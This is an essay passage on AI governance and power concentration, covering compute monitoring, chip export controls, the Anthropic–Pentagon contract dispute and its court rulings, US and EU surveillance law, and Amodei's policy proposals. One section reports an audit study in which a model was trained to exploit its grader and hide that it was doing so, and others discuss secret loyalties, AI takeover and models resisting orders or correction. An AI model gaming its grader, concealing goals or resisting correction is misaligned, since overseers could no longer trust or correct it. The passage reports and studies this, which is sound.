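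The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting access to AI is the wrong approach. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They argue that trying to limit who has powerful AI will fail because many people know how to build it and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that the attempt would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies whose failure could harm everyone.

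Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. For instance, defenders can use AI to find and fix software flaws before hackers find them with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to protect the foundations of democracy, including a free press. These protections help directly against oppression without making any AI harder to control.

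AI's proofs of open theorems do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, which depends on how fast people put AI to use. But resilience works best when people can recover from a failure and learn from it. It offers less protection against an AI takeover or a dictatorship that nobody can remove, because either could happen before people have learned how to prevent it. Fast automation of AI research would also leave less time to build defences. For present harms such as fraud and hacking, Narayanan and Kapoor have much the stronger argument.

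### Monitoring to enforce limits

A limit on dangerous AI has little effect unless someone can check that developers comply. Inspectors could count the chips in data centres or require cloud companies to report very large training runs. These checks would apply to machines and a small number of companies, so they should not threaten anyone's privacy at first.

Dangerous AI may get cheaper to build, which would make inspections more intrusive. If a system needs 100,000 chips today and the number falls by two-thirds each year, it will need about 400 in five years, and inspectors would have to visit universities and medium-sized businesses too. Bostrom took this reasoning further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI screened the recordings for anyone building a weapon that could destroy civilisation.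 He offered this as an extreme remedy for an extreme danger and recognised that a tyrant could use it.

Monitoring for misuse already creates a milder conflict. Anthropic discovered the Malian and Chinese operations because it checks customers' use of Claude for misuse. The same checks could reveal a dissident's questions, and a government could demand the records. Companies can reduce this risk by deleting records quickly and releasing them only under a court order, but this also leaves investigators with less evidence.

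### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei credited these controls with much of the American lead in AI and called for tighter ones. He thinks a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The controls might also give the leading developers time to be careful, if they choose to be.

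Controls come too late to stop the facial recognition and policing platforms that China already has. They are more likely to delay tools that would let a ruler do without officials and soldiers, because such tools would need far more computing power.

The other objection is that denying power to Beijing makes the American government and American companies stronger relative to everyone else, including American citizens. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries, and require every member to reject AI-powered repression. That requirement would answer the objection if someone could enforce it. It would be hardest to enforce against the United States, which has the least to fear from exclusion because its companies design most of the chips.

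### Measures that could help with both

An auditor looking for a hidden goal in an AI system doesn't need to know whether a person planted it or training produced it by accident. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested such audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only put questions to the model and failed, much like the auditors in Kwon and colleagues' work on secret loyalties. So audits can work if auditors get enough access, though these teams knew there was something to find.

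The evidence on training models to refuse unlawful seizures of power is more mixed. Claude declined some requests from oppressive governments and granted others after the user rephrased them. No one has seen how a model behaves in a real coup.

Refusal can also conflict with keeping AI under control. A model that disobeys orders it thinks are illegitimate may misjudge the situation, or a plotter may convince it that the lawful government is staging the coup. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say the model should object openly and decline to help, without deceiving people or resisting correction. This is sensible, but a model that accepts correction offers no protection against a plotter who controls its training.

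Public rules on how a model should behave, such as Claude's constitution, make departures from them easier to spot. If a company has promised that its model treats politicians even-handedly, users who notice it favouring one of them can cite that promise. But nobody has measured whether companies with published rules misuse their models less, and the rules for specialised military versions may differ.

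Whistleblowers could expose secret loyalties in AI models as well as ignored safety warnings. Evidence from other industries suggests that protection and rewards matter. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees brought to light 17 per cent of the fraud cases it studied at large American companies, but 41 per cent of those in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. But it defines these mainly by deaths and financial damage, including from AI that evades its developer's control, so an engineer who found that a model secretly served the company's chief executive might not be sure of protection.

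Shared access would let courts, legislatures and opposition parties use AI as capable as the government's. A company can provide this access while keeping the model's weights on its own computers, so open weights are not required. There is no direct evidence that shared access would prevent a seizure of power, and whoever runs those computers could still cut off the other users' access.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

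In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a company may limit how a government uses the company's AI. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

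Both bans were in writing, but Anthropic could not enforce them in practice. It could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, so it could monitor the US military less closely than it could an ordinary customer. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense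 Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. In early March Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws.

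The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited the company's insistence on the bans, its statements to the press, and a question one of its executives had asked a contractor about an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use there.

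Michael later added that Anthropic had expected officers to call for permission in real time if they needed an exception to either ban. If so, the Pentagon had a legitimate complaint, because a military cannot fight a war that way. But the Pentagon did not act as if it feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

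Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Lin ruled in its favour on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her court concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that this meant covert acts, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She also found no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered milder measures, as the law required.

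On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result by 2–1 under the other law, a 2018 act on supply chain security. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that this act covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product and so deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its opinions. In their view, balancing the risks is a matter for "the President and the Secretary of War" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

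Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate", which appears in the act alongside "sabotage", as requiring deliberate deception. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. By then the Pentagon had stopped using Claude,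 more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

Neither court gave companies a right to decide how the military uses AI. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The courts differed over whether the Pentagon may also label a supplier a security risk for refusing its terms. Because that label can lose a supplier its other customers, it will make companies across the industry more hesitant to refuse.

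Even if Anthropic wins in the end, a ban in one company's contract is weak protection against surveillance when a competitor will sign without it. Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives" deciding such questions also has force, since people who worry about concentrated power worry about AI companies as well as governments. But the objection supports having Congress set the limits rather than having no limits.

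The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage developers from training models to refuse unlawful orders. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Refusing to help with a coup would not breach a promise to allow all lawful uses, but a supplier could not be certain that a future defence secretary, especially one planning a coup, would agree.

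### What US and EU law cover

The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so how much Anthropic's surveillance ban matters in practice depends on what American law allows. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar records from data brokers without a warrant, and they can read whatever people post in public. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop most such purchases, but the Senate never passed it, and in June 2026 Amodei said the loophole was still open.

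American law mainly regulates how the government obtains information and places far fewer limits on what officials may infer from information they already have. A phone's location on one evening, a single purchase or a public comment reveals little. An AI system that combines a year of all three for everyone in a city could pick out who attends a particular mosque, who is seeing a psychiatrist and who has been meeting a journalist. Officials might be able to buy each record legally, and they would not need a judge's approval to draw these conclusions.

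The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, whoever supplies the data. The bans below have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, companies that break them have been liable to fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Banned use | Main exceptions |
|---|---|
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Finding missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; locating suspects in listed crimes that carry at least four years in prison |
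| Using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering biometric data that someone acquired lawfully |
| Building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras | None |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or character, if this leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting | Lawful assessments for a specific purpose, such as creditworthiness |
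| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Helping a person assess a suspect on the basis of objective facts |
| Inferring emotions at work or in schools | Medical and safety uses |

To use one of the exceptions for live identification, police also need a national law that permits it and approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

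These rules would prohibit a Uyghur detector and, in most circumstances, a van that scans a student protest. The Act's exceptions would not cover live identification of people at a banned Pride march if they risk only a fine. But police could film the march and search the recording afterwards, which the Act treats as high-risk but does not ban. Scoring welfare applicants for fraud, as Amsterdam tried to do, is also high-risk but legal. The detailed rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, until the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027.

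The largest gap is that the Act does not apply to AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European version of the Pentagon's contract would therefore fall outside it. A government that called its protesters a threat to national security might try to use the same exemption, and the courts would decide whether it could.

### Amodei's proposals for governments and companies

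Amodei's June 2026 essay contains four proposals for restraining governments:

1. Fully autonomous weapons should answer to courts, legislatures and senior officials. Judges or a legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate authority.
2. The law should ban the use of these weapons inside the country, ideally by police as well as soldiers.
3. Congress should close the data broker loophole.
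4. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government uses against them.

An off switch controlled by judges would help with both dangers, since it could stop weapons whether the fault lay with their commander or their software. Neither the president nor the AI could be able to tamper with it, and nobody has shown how to build such a switch. The ban on domestic use is simpler, because armed drones over an American city would openly break it, and soldiers and officials would know that without waiting for a court.

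The right to AI advice would have helped someone like Chermaine Leysner in her dispute with the Dutch tax authority, but it would not have made the two sides equal. The authority could still have demanded the money while she waited for a decision.

Amodei proposes mandatory testing of AI companies' models by independent experts, and would let the government block a model that fails. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. They would not cover secret loyalties, so a model built to serve one executive could pass. The power to block models would also give the government a new way to pressure companies that annoy it. Amodei wants protections against political favouritism, and his own company's experience with the Pentagon shows that they would need to be strong. He also says AI companies need more internal checks than ordinary firms.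 One example he gives is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

Anthropic published a draft law on testing with the essay and promised to spend money supporting it, but the civil liberties proposals are only ideas to consider. Yet a law closing the data broker loophole would be fairly ordinary. It would not make any AI system harder to control, and Congress could pass it without first deciding how likely a coup or an AI takeover is. It would also narrow what the Pentagon can do under any company's contract that allows all lawful uses.
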